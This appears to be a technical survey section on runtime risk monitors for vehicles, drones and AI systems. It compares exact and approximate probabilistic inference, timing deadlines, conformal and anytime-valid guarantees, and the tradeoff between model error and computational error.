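Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 6.2 metres, or about 450 ms. If the camera and detector take 200 ms and the brakes take 100 ms to respond, 150 ms remain for computing the risk.

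The monitor can't spend all of this time on inference, because the pedestrian may appear just after a sensor reading. The monitor may then have to wait one full sensor period *T* for the next reading before it computes for a time *C*, so *T* + *C* ≤ 150 ms. It also has to finish before the next reading arrives, or it falls behind, so *C* ≤ *T*. With 20 readings per second, *T* is 50 ms. The first condition allows 100 ms of computation, but the second limits the latency budget to 50 ms. If the monitor waits for three suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm, the delay grows to 3*T* + *C*, which leaves no time for computation at 20 readings per second. Software agents often have more time, as in the file-sharing example.

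*C* has to be the monitor's longest running time, not its average. A monitor that usually takes 10 ms but takes 60 ms once in 10,000 runs would miss a 50 ms deadline about every eight minutes. Tests show only the longest time observed so far, so to guarantee a maximum, engineers also have to analyse the program, the processor and any other software that shares the processor.

### NASA's compiled diagnostic networks

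Some of the earliest measurements come from NASA's Ames Research Center, where engineers built a working electrical power system like those in aircraft and spacecraft. It has three batteries and two groups of loads, such as lamps, fans and a pump. In *Probabilistic Model-Based Diagnosis*, Mengshoel, Chavira and colleagues describe a Bayesian network that diagnoses the system's faults. The network has a hidden health variable for every component and sensor. A relay, for example, can be healthy, stuck open or stuck closed.

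A program generates the network from a short description of the wiring, and a compiler turns it into an arithmetic circuit before deployment. The network has 503 variables and 579 links. Finding the most probable explanation of the sensor readings took 0.26 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 ms. Variable elimination and junction trees also performed well but took roughly ten times as long or more.

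The mean and standard deviation alone do not guarantee that every run will meet a deadline. With these values, as many as 1 run in 60,000 could take longer than 50 ms, or one every 50 minutes at 20 runs per second. Such slow runs are unlikely for a circuit, though, because it performs the same operations whatever the evidence.

The network suits compilation because it has only 77 more links than the 502 in a tree with the same 503 variables, and because much of the system's behaviour is deterministic, which puts many zeros in the tables. The most probable explanation is a poor guide to risk, as the fog example showed, but a second pass through the same kind of circuit gives the probability of each fault. The model leaves out time, and all its variables are discrete. Mengshoel and colleagues report that networks built this way achieved the best overall scores in the industrial track of a 2009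 diagnosis competition.

NASA researchers later designed a similar monitor for the Swift, an experimental electric drone with a 13-metre wingspan. In *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*, Schumann, Rozier and colleagues put it on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuitry. The chip only reads signals from the aircraft, so it doesn't slow the flight software or require costly recertification. Sensor and software data arrive about 20 times a second or faster, and the monitor must detect rule violations within time limits known in advance.

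Schumann and colleagues considered dynamic Bayesian networks too computationally demanding for many applications of this kind. They therefore used separate monitors to check the flight's history against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One rule requires the drone to reach 600 feet within five minutes of takeoff. Each monitor outputs "true", "false" or "unknown", and a static Bayesian network uses these outputs as evidence.

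Kulkarni and Schumann's *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks* uses the same division to diagnose faults in a drone's electric powertrain, again because dynamic networks scale poorly. The division reduces the computation needed for inference but discards information. For example, one rule forbids drawing more than 50 amperes from the battery for over 60 seconds. A current that stays above the limit for 59 seconds satisfies the rule just as a normal current does, so the network can't distinguish the two without another signal.

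### ReSonAte and bow-tie diagrams

A self-driving car's risk depends on the traffic around it as well as on its own faults. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates this risk with a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers use to trace how an everyday event can turn into an accident. The diagram shows threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the connecting lines can stop the sequence.

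In their driving example, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. Control is lost when the car approaches one of them too fast, and the consequence is a collision. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car, and the second is automatic emergency braking. If the threats occur at rates λ₁ and λ₂ per minute, the neural network handles them with probabilities *b*₁ and *b*₂, and emergency braking works with probability *b*₃, the collision rate is

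(λ₁ × (1 − *b*₁) + λ₂ × (1 − *b*₂)) × (1 − *b*₃).

For example, suppose the car meets one vehicle per minute and one pedestrian every two minutes. If the neural network handles 90% of these encounters and emergency braking handles 80% of the rest, the collision rate is 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 per minute. If a blurred camera lowers the neural network's success rate to 60%, the collision rate rises to 0.12 per minute.

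ReSonAte updates the barriers' probabilities during the drive, using the weather, known component failures and detectors for blurred, blocked or unfamiliar images. Hartsell and colleagues used simulations to estimate how each factor affects a barrier, including 300 simulations for the neural network's response to vehicles. At runtime, the program only evaluates a few short formulas.

The program is fast because it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the weather is known exactly and that barrier failures are independent given the state of the car and its surroundings. In the example, assuming independence gives a 2% chance that both barriers fail in an encounter, but an undetected fault that affects both could raise it to 10%. The diagram also allows paths to join or split only at the central event, so it can't represent more complicated interactions.

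Hartsell and colleagues note that vehicles often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds. The risk calculation itself took 0.3 ms, but the detectors that supply its evidence took much longer:

| Running on the car's computer | Average time per cycle |
|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 24 ms |
| Driving network and detectors | 217 ms |
| Driving network, detectors and risk calculation | 218 ms |

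These are averages from simulated driving, on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor and four graphics cards. At 50 km/h, a car travels three metres in 218 ms. Much of the added time came from a neural network that checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. Over 608 simulated drives, the estimated risk rose with the number of collisions, but estimates above one collision per minute tended to be too high.

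### Low-precision arithmetic on small processors

Small devices can also run into numerical errors, because a circuit multiplies many probabilities and the product can become too small for the processor to represent. Standard 32-bit arithmetic loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds even smaller values to zero. A conditional query, which divides one probability by another, can then produce 0/0.

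One solution is to build a chip for the circuit. Shah and Meert's (2021) program, *ProbLP*, calculates the worst-case error of low-precision number formats, uses a model of the hardware's energy consumption to select an efficient one, and then generates the hardware design.

Leslin, Trapp and Andraud (2025), in *Hardware-efficient tractable probabilistic inference for TinyML Neurosymbolic AI applications*, use an ordinary ESP32 microcontroller. It runs at 240 MHz and has hardware for 32-bit arithmetic, but must emulate 64-bit arithmetic in software, which is slow. The smallest nonzero output of one circuit is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵³, which is too small for 32 bits. To keep values within range, they replace every weight θ in the circuit with its *n*th root, θ^(1/*n*). With square roots, the smallest output becomes 3.6 × 10⁻²⁷, which fits. Raising the result to the *n*th power recovers the original probability.

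| Circuit | Variables | Smallest nonzero output | Time with 64 bits | Time with 32 bits and roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNetFlix | 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵³ | 10.7 ms | 2.5 ms |
| DNA | 180 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁷¹ | 13.9 ms | 3.0 ms |
| Consistency check for an image classifier | 19 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | 13.8 ms | 2.8 ms |

The compressed circuits ran 4.3 to 5 times faster. On an FPGA, the method made 16-bit arithmetic possible, which required 72% to 82% fewer storage elements and 40% to 53% fewer logic elements. Leslin and colleagues report no energy measurements, though smaller hardware often uses less energy.

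The method is exact only when every variable has an observed value. In a deterministic circuit, only one term of each sum is then nonzero, and the root of a product equals the product of the roots. If a variable is unobserved, the circuit adds several terms, and the sum of their square roots is not the square root of their sum. In the fog example, with a silent detector and low visibility, a circuit with square-rooted weights would give a risk of 0.68% instead of 1.13%, so the monitor would not raise an alarm at the 1% threshold.

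A monitor could still use the method by enumerating the unobserved values, but only if there are few of them. It could also multiply intermediate results by a known factor whenever they become too small, which also works for sums. In tests by Leslin and colleagues, this happened about 28 times on average, and their version had to restart the calculation each time.

They also ran the third circuit together with the image classifier it checks. Each image took 624 ms, of which the circuit used 3 ms.

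### SENTIL on public roads

SENTIL, a program for checking temporal-logic rules that include probabilities, has run in a real car. One such rule is "with probability at least 99%, there will be no collision in the next ten seconds". Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, describe three steps:

1. Before deployment, the program compares sensor readings with the true values and fits a probability distribution to the errors.
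2. When a reading arrives, it uses this distribution to draw many possible true signals.
3. It checks the rule on each of them and reports the share that satisfy it, with a confidence interval.

Suppose a rule requires a distance of at least 5 metres with 99% probability, and a sensor with a typical error of 0.2 metres measures 5.3 metres. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that the true distance is at least 5 metres is only about 93%, so the program reports a violation even though the measured distance is above the limit.

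This probability describes uncertainty about the signals, for rules that engineers chose in advance. SENTIL does not answer arbitrary conditional queries. In the fog example, it could not calculate the probability of a pedestrian given low visibility and no detection, because that requires a model of how often pedestrians appear and how often the detector misses them. Another program would have to supply that probability.

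Rules about time can require the program to look back over many readings. To check that the distance stayed above 5 metres for ten seconds, the program needs only the smallest value in that period. When a new reading arrives, the program removes any older, larger values from its list, since they can no longer be the minimum. Each reading enters and leaves the list at most once, so the average work per reading stays constant however long the period is. A single reading can still trigger many removals, but at 85 readings per second a ten-second list has at most about 850 entries.

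Quansah and Bonnah installed the program on a Raspberry Pi 4, a $55 computer with four 1.5 GHz cores, and monitored 60 rules during a two-hour drive of 87 km. The sensors delivered 85 readings per second, so each cycle had to finish within 11.76 ms. All 612,000 cycles met this deadline, taking 9.57 ms on average and 11.09 ms at most. The monitor detected 23 violations, including three in which the probability of avoiding a collision fell below the required level.

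The longest cycle left a margin of only 0.67 ms, and two hours without a missed deadline doesn't rule out rare misses. A monitor that missed one deadline every 40 minutes on average would still have a 5% chance of missing none in two hours.

The speed also limits how many samples the program can draw. Each rule took about 0.16 ms on average, or 960,000 clock cycles across the four cores. Drawing the 18,400 samples calculated earlier for an error of one percentage point would leave about 50 clock cycles per sample. The results from the drive do not include the number of samples, so the accuracy of the probabilities is unclear.

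In a separate driving simulation, SENTIL processed 500 readings per second, with a deadline of 2 ms for each. It finished 99% of them within 1.83 ms, but the other 1%, or five readings per second, took longer. Quansah and Bonnah reported an average delay of 2.1 ms from measurement to detection, including data transmission. Estimating the probability of very rare events takes much longer. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, a method that repeatedly copies the simulations closest to failure took 8.3 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, while ordinary sampling took 70 minutes.

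### Recomputing only what has changed

Roads and buildings stay the same for a drone's whole flight while the drone's position changes constantly, so a monitor can save work by storing the results that depend only on the map.

*Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that computes the probability that a drone would comply with flight rules at each point on a map. Suppose a rule requires a distance of more than 15 metres from any road, and a point's estimated distance from the nearest road is 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The probability of compliance there is about 84%. The program combines many such probabilities using logical rules. It treats each point separately, so running time grows in proportion to the number of points, and several processor cores can share the work. According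 to the paper, the method is still too slow for many changing situations.

Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Knowledge Representation and Asynchronous Reasoning*, address this with reactive circuits, which store intermediate results and rearrange themselves according to how often each input changes. In one of their examples, an event *d* depends on three independent inputs:

Pr(*d*) = Pr(*a*) × Pr(*b*) × Pr(not *c*) + Pr(not *a*) × Pr(*b*) × Pr(*c*).

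Evaluating this formula takes four multiplications and one addition. If *a* changes more often than the others, the circuit stores Pr(*b*) × Pr(not *c*) and Pr(*b*) × Pr(*c*). A change in *a* then requires only three operations, while a change in *b* or *c* still requires five. If *a* changes five times a second and the others once each, the total falls from 35 operations per second to 25.

Storing results can save much more computation on larger formulas, but it mainly reduces the average amount. If an input that affects every stored result changes, the circuit has to recompute all of them, so a deadline has to allow time for this.

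*Right in Time* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2026) applied reactive circuits to flight rules for about 64 km² of New York City. A drone may fly over parks and water or near main roads, but it must stay more than 200 metres from hospitals and more than 100 metres from ships and other drones. The ship positions came from real reports, and simulated drones reported their positions twice a second. On a desktop computer, the program updated the probability of compliance at 40,000 points about ten times a second. Without reactive circuits, each update took about 42 seconds.

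The running time rose sharply whenever new ship positions arrived, and even a typical update took about 100 ms, which is double a 50 ms budget. If the area is square, the points are 40 metres apart, which is coarse for rules that involve distances of 15 or 35 metres. A monitor for a single drone would need far fewer points, but they would have to be spaced more closely.

The program also ignored changes of 0.003 or less in its inputs. If those inputs are probabilities, the two that change, for ships and drones, could together shift the result by up to 0.6 percentage points. A shift of that size matters little when the probability of compliance is 60%, but it could hide a violation risk close to a 1% threshold. Setting the cutoff to zero would restore exact answers but require more frequent updates.

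Part of the speedup in the earlier work on reactive circuits comes from comparing them with a slow baseline. Kohaut and colleagues simulated seven drones and computed the probability that any two of them were less than 25 metres apart. The baseline added up the probabilities of all 2²¹ − 1 combinations in which at least one of the 21 pairs was too close, and reactive circuits were several orders of magnitude faster. But the formula treats the pairwise distances as independent, so an ordinary circuit could multiply the 21 pairs' probabilities of being safe and subtract the result from 1. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because two drones that are both close to a third are probably close to each other.

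### Query richness and measured speed

The table shows what each system can compute and how long it took. The times come from different hardware and cover different parts of the system, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| System | Available queries | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| NASA power-system circuit, 503 variables | most probable explanation for any sensor readings; fault probabilities with a second pass | 0.26 ms on average for the explanation |
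| Compressed circuits on an ESP32, 19 to 180 variables | probability of one complete combination of values | 2.5 to 3.0 ms |
| ReSonAte | collision rate for a known state of the car and its surroundings | 0.3 ms on average; 218 ms with driving network and detectors |
| SENTIL on a Raspberry Pi 4 | 60 fixed rules, with probabilities estimated by sampling | 9.57 ms on average, 11.09 ms at most |
| Reactive circuits for New York | compliance with one fixed set of rules at 40,000 points | about 100 ms, with longer spikes |

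NASA's circuit supports the richest queries and was the fastest on average. It can therefore answer rich queries exactly, well within tens of milliseconds, when the network is sparse, largely deterministic and fixed before deployment. None of these measurements shows that this is possible for a dense traffic scene in which ten or twenty road users influence one another. The other systems are fast because they fix the question in advance, assume independent inputs, require complete observations or accept sampling error.

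Only the SENTIL drive has a longest observed time, and none of the systems has a proven maximum for its whole chain of computation. Two systems, ReSonAte and the ESP32 image classifier, have timings for both the neural networks and the risk or consistency calculation. Inference took less than 1% of the total time in each, so even instantaneous inference would not have brought either within 50 ms.

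## Exact answers from an inexact model

A monitor's risk estimate can contain two kinds of error. Computational error is the difference between the estimate and the exact probability under the model. Model error is the difference between that probability and how often harm actually occurs. Exact inference removes only the computational error.

Suppose the detector in the fog example actually misses 80% of pedestrians in fog, but the monitor's table still has the original 40%. When the detector is silent and visibility is low, the actual risk is

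(0.0036 + 0.00009) / 0.16956 ≈ 2.18%.

The monitor reports 1.13%, which is correct for its model but about half the real risk. With a threshold of 2%, the car carries on when it should slow down. The earlier credal network, which allowed for a miss rate of 30% to 50%, would have failed too, because its upper bound was 1.68%.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Verification results are only as good as the model behind them, so *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second monitor that tests the model. At each step, this monitor scores the model's prediction of the next state against the state that follows. One option, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. With two possible states, a 90% prediction scores 0.02 if it comes true and 1.62 if it doesn't. The monitor reports an interval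 for the model's expected score so far, and with high probability the interval contains that score at every step. An update takes about 0.26 ms even with a million possible next states.

This method requires the monitor to see the full state. The fog monitor sees only its two sensors, and their readings can't always reveal which number in the model is wrong:

| What is true in fog | Detector silent and visibility low | Risk in that situation |
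|---|---|---|
| The detector behaves as in the original tables | 16.8% of the time | 1.13% |
| It misses 80% of pedestrians instead of 40% | 17.0% of the time | 2.18% |
| It fires on an empty road 2.9% of the time instead of 5% | 17.0% of the time | 1.11% |

The last two rows produce the same frequencies for every combination of sensor readings, so sensor data alone cannot distinguish them, yet the risk in one is twice that in the other. To tell them apart, engineers need cases where they later found out whether a pedestrian was there. Of 1,000 such cases with a silent detector and low visibility, about 11 would involve a pedestrian under the original model, compared with about 22 if the miss rate were 80%.

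### Learning a cautious monitor

Skurka and colleagues learn models that represent uncertainty about their own probabilities. They define the ideal monitor as the one with the smallest average squared error among all monitors that receive the same observations. If engineers know the true hidden Markov model, forward filtering is the ideal monitor. A cautious monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one, but both can still miss a danger.

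A cautious monitor uses an interval for each transition probability instead of a single value, and reports the highest risk consistent with those intervals. In the icy-road model, suppose the probability of leaving the road from a dry stretch is between 5% and 15%, instead of exactly 10%. The risk after the readings dry, icy, icy is then between 55% and 63%, and the monitor reports 63%.

The program learns the intervals from simulated runs. Each interval starts wide and has a strength, which acts like a number of imaginary earlier observations. For example, if an interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99 with strength 10, and 30 of 100 visits to a state led to a particular next state, the new lower end is (10 × 0.01 + 30) / 110, or about 0.27, and the new upper end is (10 × 0.99 + 30) / 110, or about 0.36. If new data contradict the current intervals, the program uses a lower strength, so the new data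 count for more.

The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, if the model has the right states. With limited data, they can be too narrow. For an observed 30 out of 100, an ordinary 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 40%, twice as wide as the interval in this example. The proof that the monitor is cautious assumes that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, so the guarantee doesn't hold if they lie outside.

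Rarely visited states keep wide intervals for a long time. The program therefore looks for traces with a large gap between the lowest and highest possible risk, and runs more simulations from the states those traces lead to. This gave an equally good monitor on one robot benchmark after exploring about two thirds as many states, but made little difference on an airport benchmark.

Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on simulated systems whose true models they knew, to compare each monitor with the ideal one. On the smaller systems, with one exception, the interval monitor missed fewer dangers than the ideal monitor at every threshold, and its false-alarm rate was close to the ideal monitor's. It can miss fewer dangers because it tends to overestimate risk. A model with single learned probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half the traces in one robot benchmark, usually by a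 small amount. In a system designed to have rarely visited regions, this model rated some high-risk traces as low-risk.

The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner could not see all the relevant variables, and the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk too. The method also scaled poorly. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every monitor's output was far from ideal, and learning did not finish within 12 hours on one with 21,520 states.

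The comparison included two monitors that learn directly from data without a model of the system's states. Both were less accurate. Skurka and colleagues attribute the poor results of one, which uses conformal prediction, to its design for systems without random behaviour. The times below are for a robot benchmark with 2,161 states and traces of 12 observations:

| Monitor | Learning time | Time per risk estimate |
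|---|---|---|
| Markov model with intervals | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Markov model with single probabilities | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 345 s, on a graphics processor | 1.6 ms |

### Conformal monitors

Conformal prediction uses the scores of past cases to give a guarantee about a new one. The guarantee requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely.

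Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, use it to warn test pilots 0.25 seconds before an aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. Their program predicts the aircraft's state that far ahead and compares the prediction with simulated flights. It gives the prediction a low score if it is closer to flights that became unsafe than to flights that stayed safe, and sounds an alarm if the score is at or below a threshold. With 50 unsafe simulated flights and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th-lowest of their scores. A new unsafe flight is equally likely to take any of 51 places in the ranking, so it triggers the alarm with probability at least 46/51, or about 90%.

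Fifty unsafe flights are too few to guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing a limit of 0.1% would take 999. In tests on simulated flights, the measured miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit. The guarantee extends to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's unknown properties come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so model error can still invalidate it.

A limit on missed alarms is also different from a risk estimate. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of unsafe flights and raises false alarms on 5% of safe ones. A flight that triggers an alarm has a 67% chance of becoming unsafe if one flight in ten does, but only a 1.8% chance if one in a thousand does. The conformal guarantee is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common unsafe flights are.

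The guarantee is also an average over all situations. If 10% of pedestrians appear in fog, a monitor could miss half of those and none of the others, and still meet a 5% limit. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) discusses proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee for each situation without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) explains that this impossibility applies when the evidence is continuous, such as a distance or a speed. Engineers can calibrate separately for each of the four pairs of readings from two binary sensors, but twenty sensors have about a million combinations of readings, and most would have no unsafe examples to calibrate on.

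Adaptive versions adjust their limits as results come in, but the usual version responds only to whether a violation occurred. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) also accounts for the violation's severity, and bounds the frequency of violations and their average cost.

Conformal monitors usually need a new calibration for each safety rule. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, avoid this for rules built from a fixed list of conditions, such as "the car kept its distance over the last ten steps". A neural network uses camera images to estimate the margin by which each condition holds, and one calibration gives a lower bound on every margin. The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and that of "A or B" is the larger.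 If the lower bounds for A and B are 3 and 1.5, the bound is 1.5 for "A and B" and 3 for "A or B". The monitor can certify any such combination, but a condition outside the list needs new training and calibration. The monitor also can't answer diagnostic queries, such as how likely fog was given a missed pedestrian.

### Anytime-valid monitors

An anytime-valid guarantee holds however often the monitor checks, so, unlike a sampled risk, it needs no correction for repeated checks. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a function *B* that assigns a non-negative number to every state, and at least 1 to every unsafe one. If *B* never rises on average from one step to the next, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most *B*'s starting value. When engineers learn *B* from data, this condition may fail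 in the real world.

The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1. At each step, it multiplies the total by 1 + *λ* × (change in *B*), where *λ* depends on earlier changes and never exceeds 1/*B*. If the condition holds, the total doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An alarm at 20 therefore limits the false-alarm rate to 5% per run.

A false alarm here means an alarm while the condition on *B* holds, whether or not harm follows. In one simulated system where the condition had failed, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, although none of the runs became unsafe. The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when it should. If *B* climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1, the limit on *λ* means the total can grow at most tenfold, so it never reaches 20, even though the system may already be unsafe.

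Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a neural network, in 180 runs with faults such as rotated commands. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs without the monitor and in 19 when alarms could stop it. The 19-run result used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which weakened the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the 10% limit, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Even with the lower threshold, some faults pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Computing *B* and updating the monitor took only 0.43 ms per step, so the delay came from collecting evidence.

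### CENTRY

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, November 2026) attempts to estimate where an AI system's risk comes from. It treats the system as a black box whose inputs and outputs the monitor can see. CENTRY's model has four groups of hidden variables. One describes the current interaction and changes quickly. The other three change slowly and represent risk from the system's data, hardware and model.

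At each step, CENTRY predicts the next interaction and measures how surprising the actual one is. It then updates its probability distribution over the hidden variables and chooses an intervention, such as disabling a data source. Neural networks approximate this distribution because exact inference in this kind of model is generally impractical. The computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the history.

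Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The assistant is usually cautious, but in one case it states without a source that no special monitoring is needed. CENTRY had given such an answer a probability of 4%. After the answer, CENTRY rates the data component at 97.7%, the hardware at 1.1% and the model at 3.6%. It then disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer, which lowers the predicted rating for the data to about 2%. These numbers are illustrative assumptions. The 97.7% is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero, not the probability of harm to a patient.

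The results so far are theorems, and Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally. One theorem gives a number of independent observations sufficient to tell which of two components has changed. For a clear change, 40 observations are enough for 95% confidence, while a change one tenth as large takes about 4,000. The theorem assumes that each component affects the system's behaviour in a distinguishable way. This assumption fails in the fog example, where more missed pedestrians and fewer false detections produce identical sensor data. Another theorem bounds the probability that the true risk exceeds its limit, but engineers first need a bound on how often the rating is low but the risk is high.

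### Whether exactness is worth a simpler model

Researchers rarely debate this question directly, but their choices of method imply different answers. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi accept approximations for life-critical decisions only if they have error bounds. Skurka and colleagues argue for explicit models that a program can reason about, and use a finite set of states so that the program can compute the highest risk in polynomial time. Banerjee and Raju prefer a richer model with approximate inference, because it can represent several sources of risk and predict the effect of an intervention before the monitor applies it. Bengio also favours approximation, using neural networks, and expects the estimates to improve with more computing power.

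In the fog example, a better model matters more than exact computation. Suppose one monitor uses the correct miss rate of 80% but estimates the risk from 10,000 samples by likelihood weighting, while another uses an incorrect miss rate of 40% and computes the risk exactly. With an alarm threshold of 2%, the sampling monitor fails to raise the alarm about 28% of the time, and the exact monitor fails every time. With 100,000 samples, the sampling monitor's failure rate drops to about 3%. Sampling errors also vary from run to run, whereas the exact monitor repeats its mistake whenever the same readings occur. Three independent runs of 10,000 samples would all fail to raise the alarm only about 2% of the time.

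Restricting a model to make it tractable can cause the same kind of error. Exact inference on the plain Chow–Liu tree described earlier gives 0.31%, while the full fog network gives 1.13%. Learned circuits also still fit images less well than diffusion models.

For rare harm, computational error can be much larger than model error. The rejection sampler described earlier used a correct model, but when the true risk was 1 in 10,000, it returned an estimate of zero about 95% of the time. An exact calculation from tables that were wrong by a factor of two would have been far more useful.

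Exact answers are also easier to audit. After an accident, an investigator can recompute the 1.13% and trace it to the 40% in the detector's table. If a sampling monitor had reported 1.7%, the investigator would first have to work out how much of the error came from random sampling and how much from the model. Saving the random numbers makes the result repeatable, but doesn't separate the two errors.

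Skurka and colleagues' results give both sides some support. With the same data, the structured models were more accurate than the model-free monitors, but hiding relevant variables made even the cautious monitor underestimate some risks.

Engineers can measure the two errors separately before deployment, when they have hours instead of milliseconds. They can run a slow, accurate method on the richer model and compare its answers with the fast monitor's on the same recorded traces. The difference shows how much error the approximation or the simpler model introduces. Comparing the slow method's answers with confirmed outcomes shows how accurately the richer model predicts what happens in the world.
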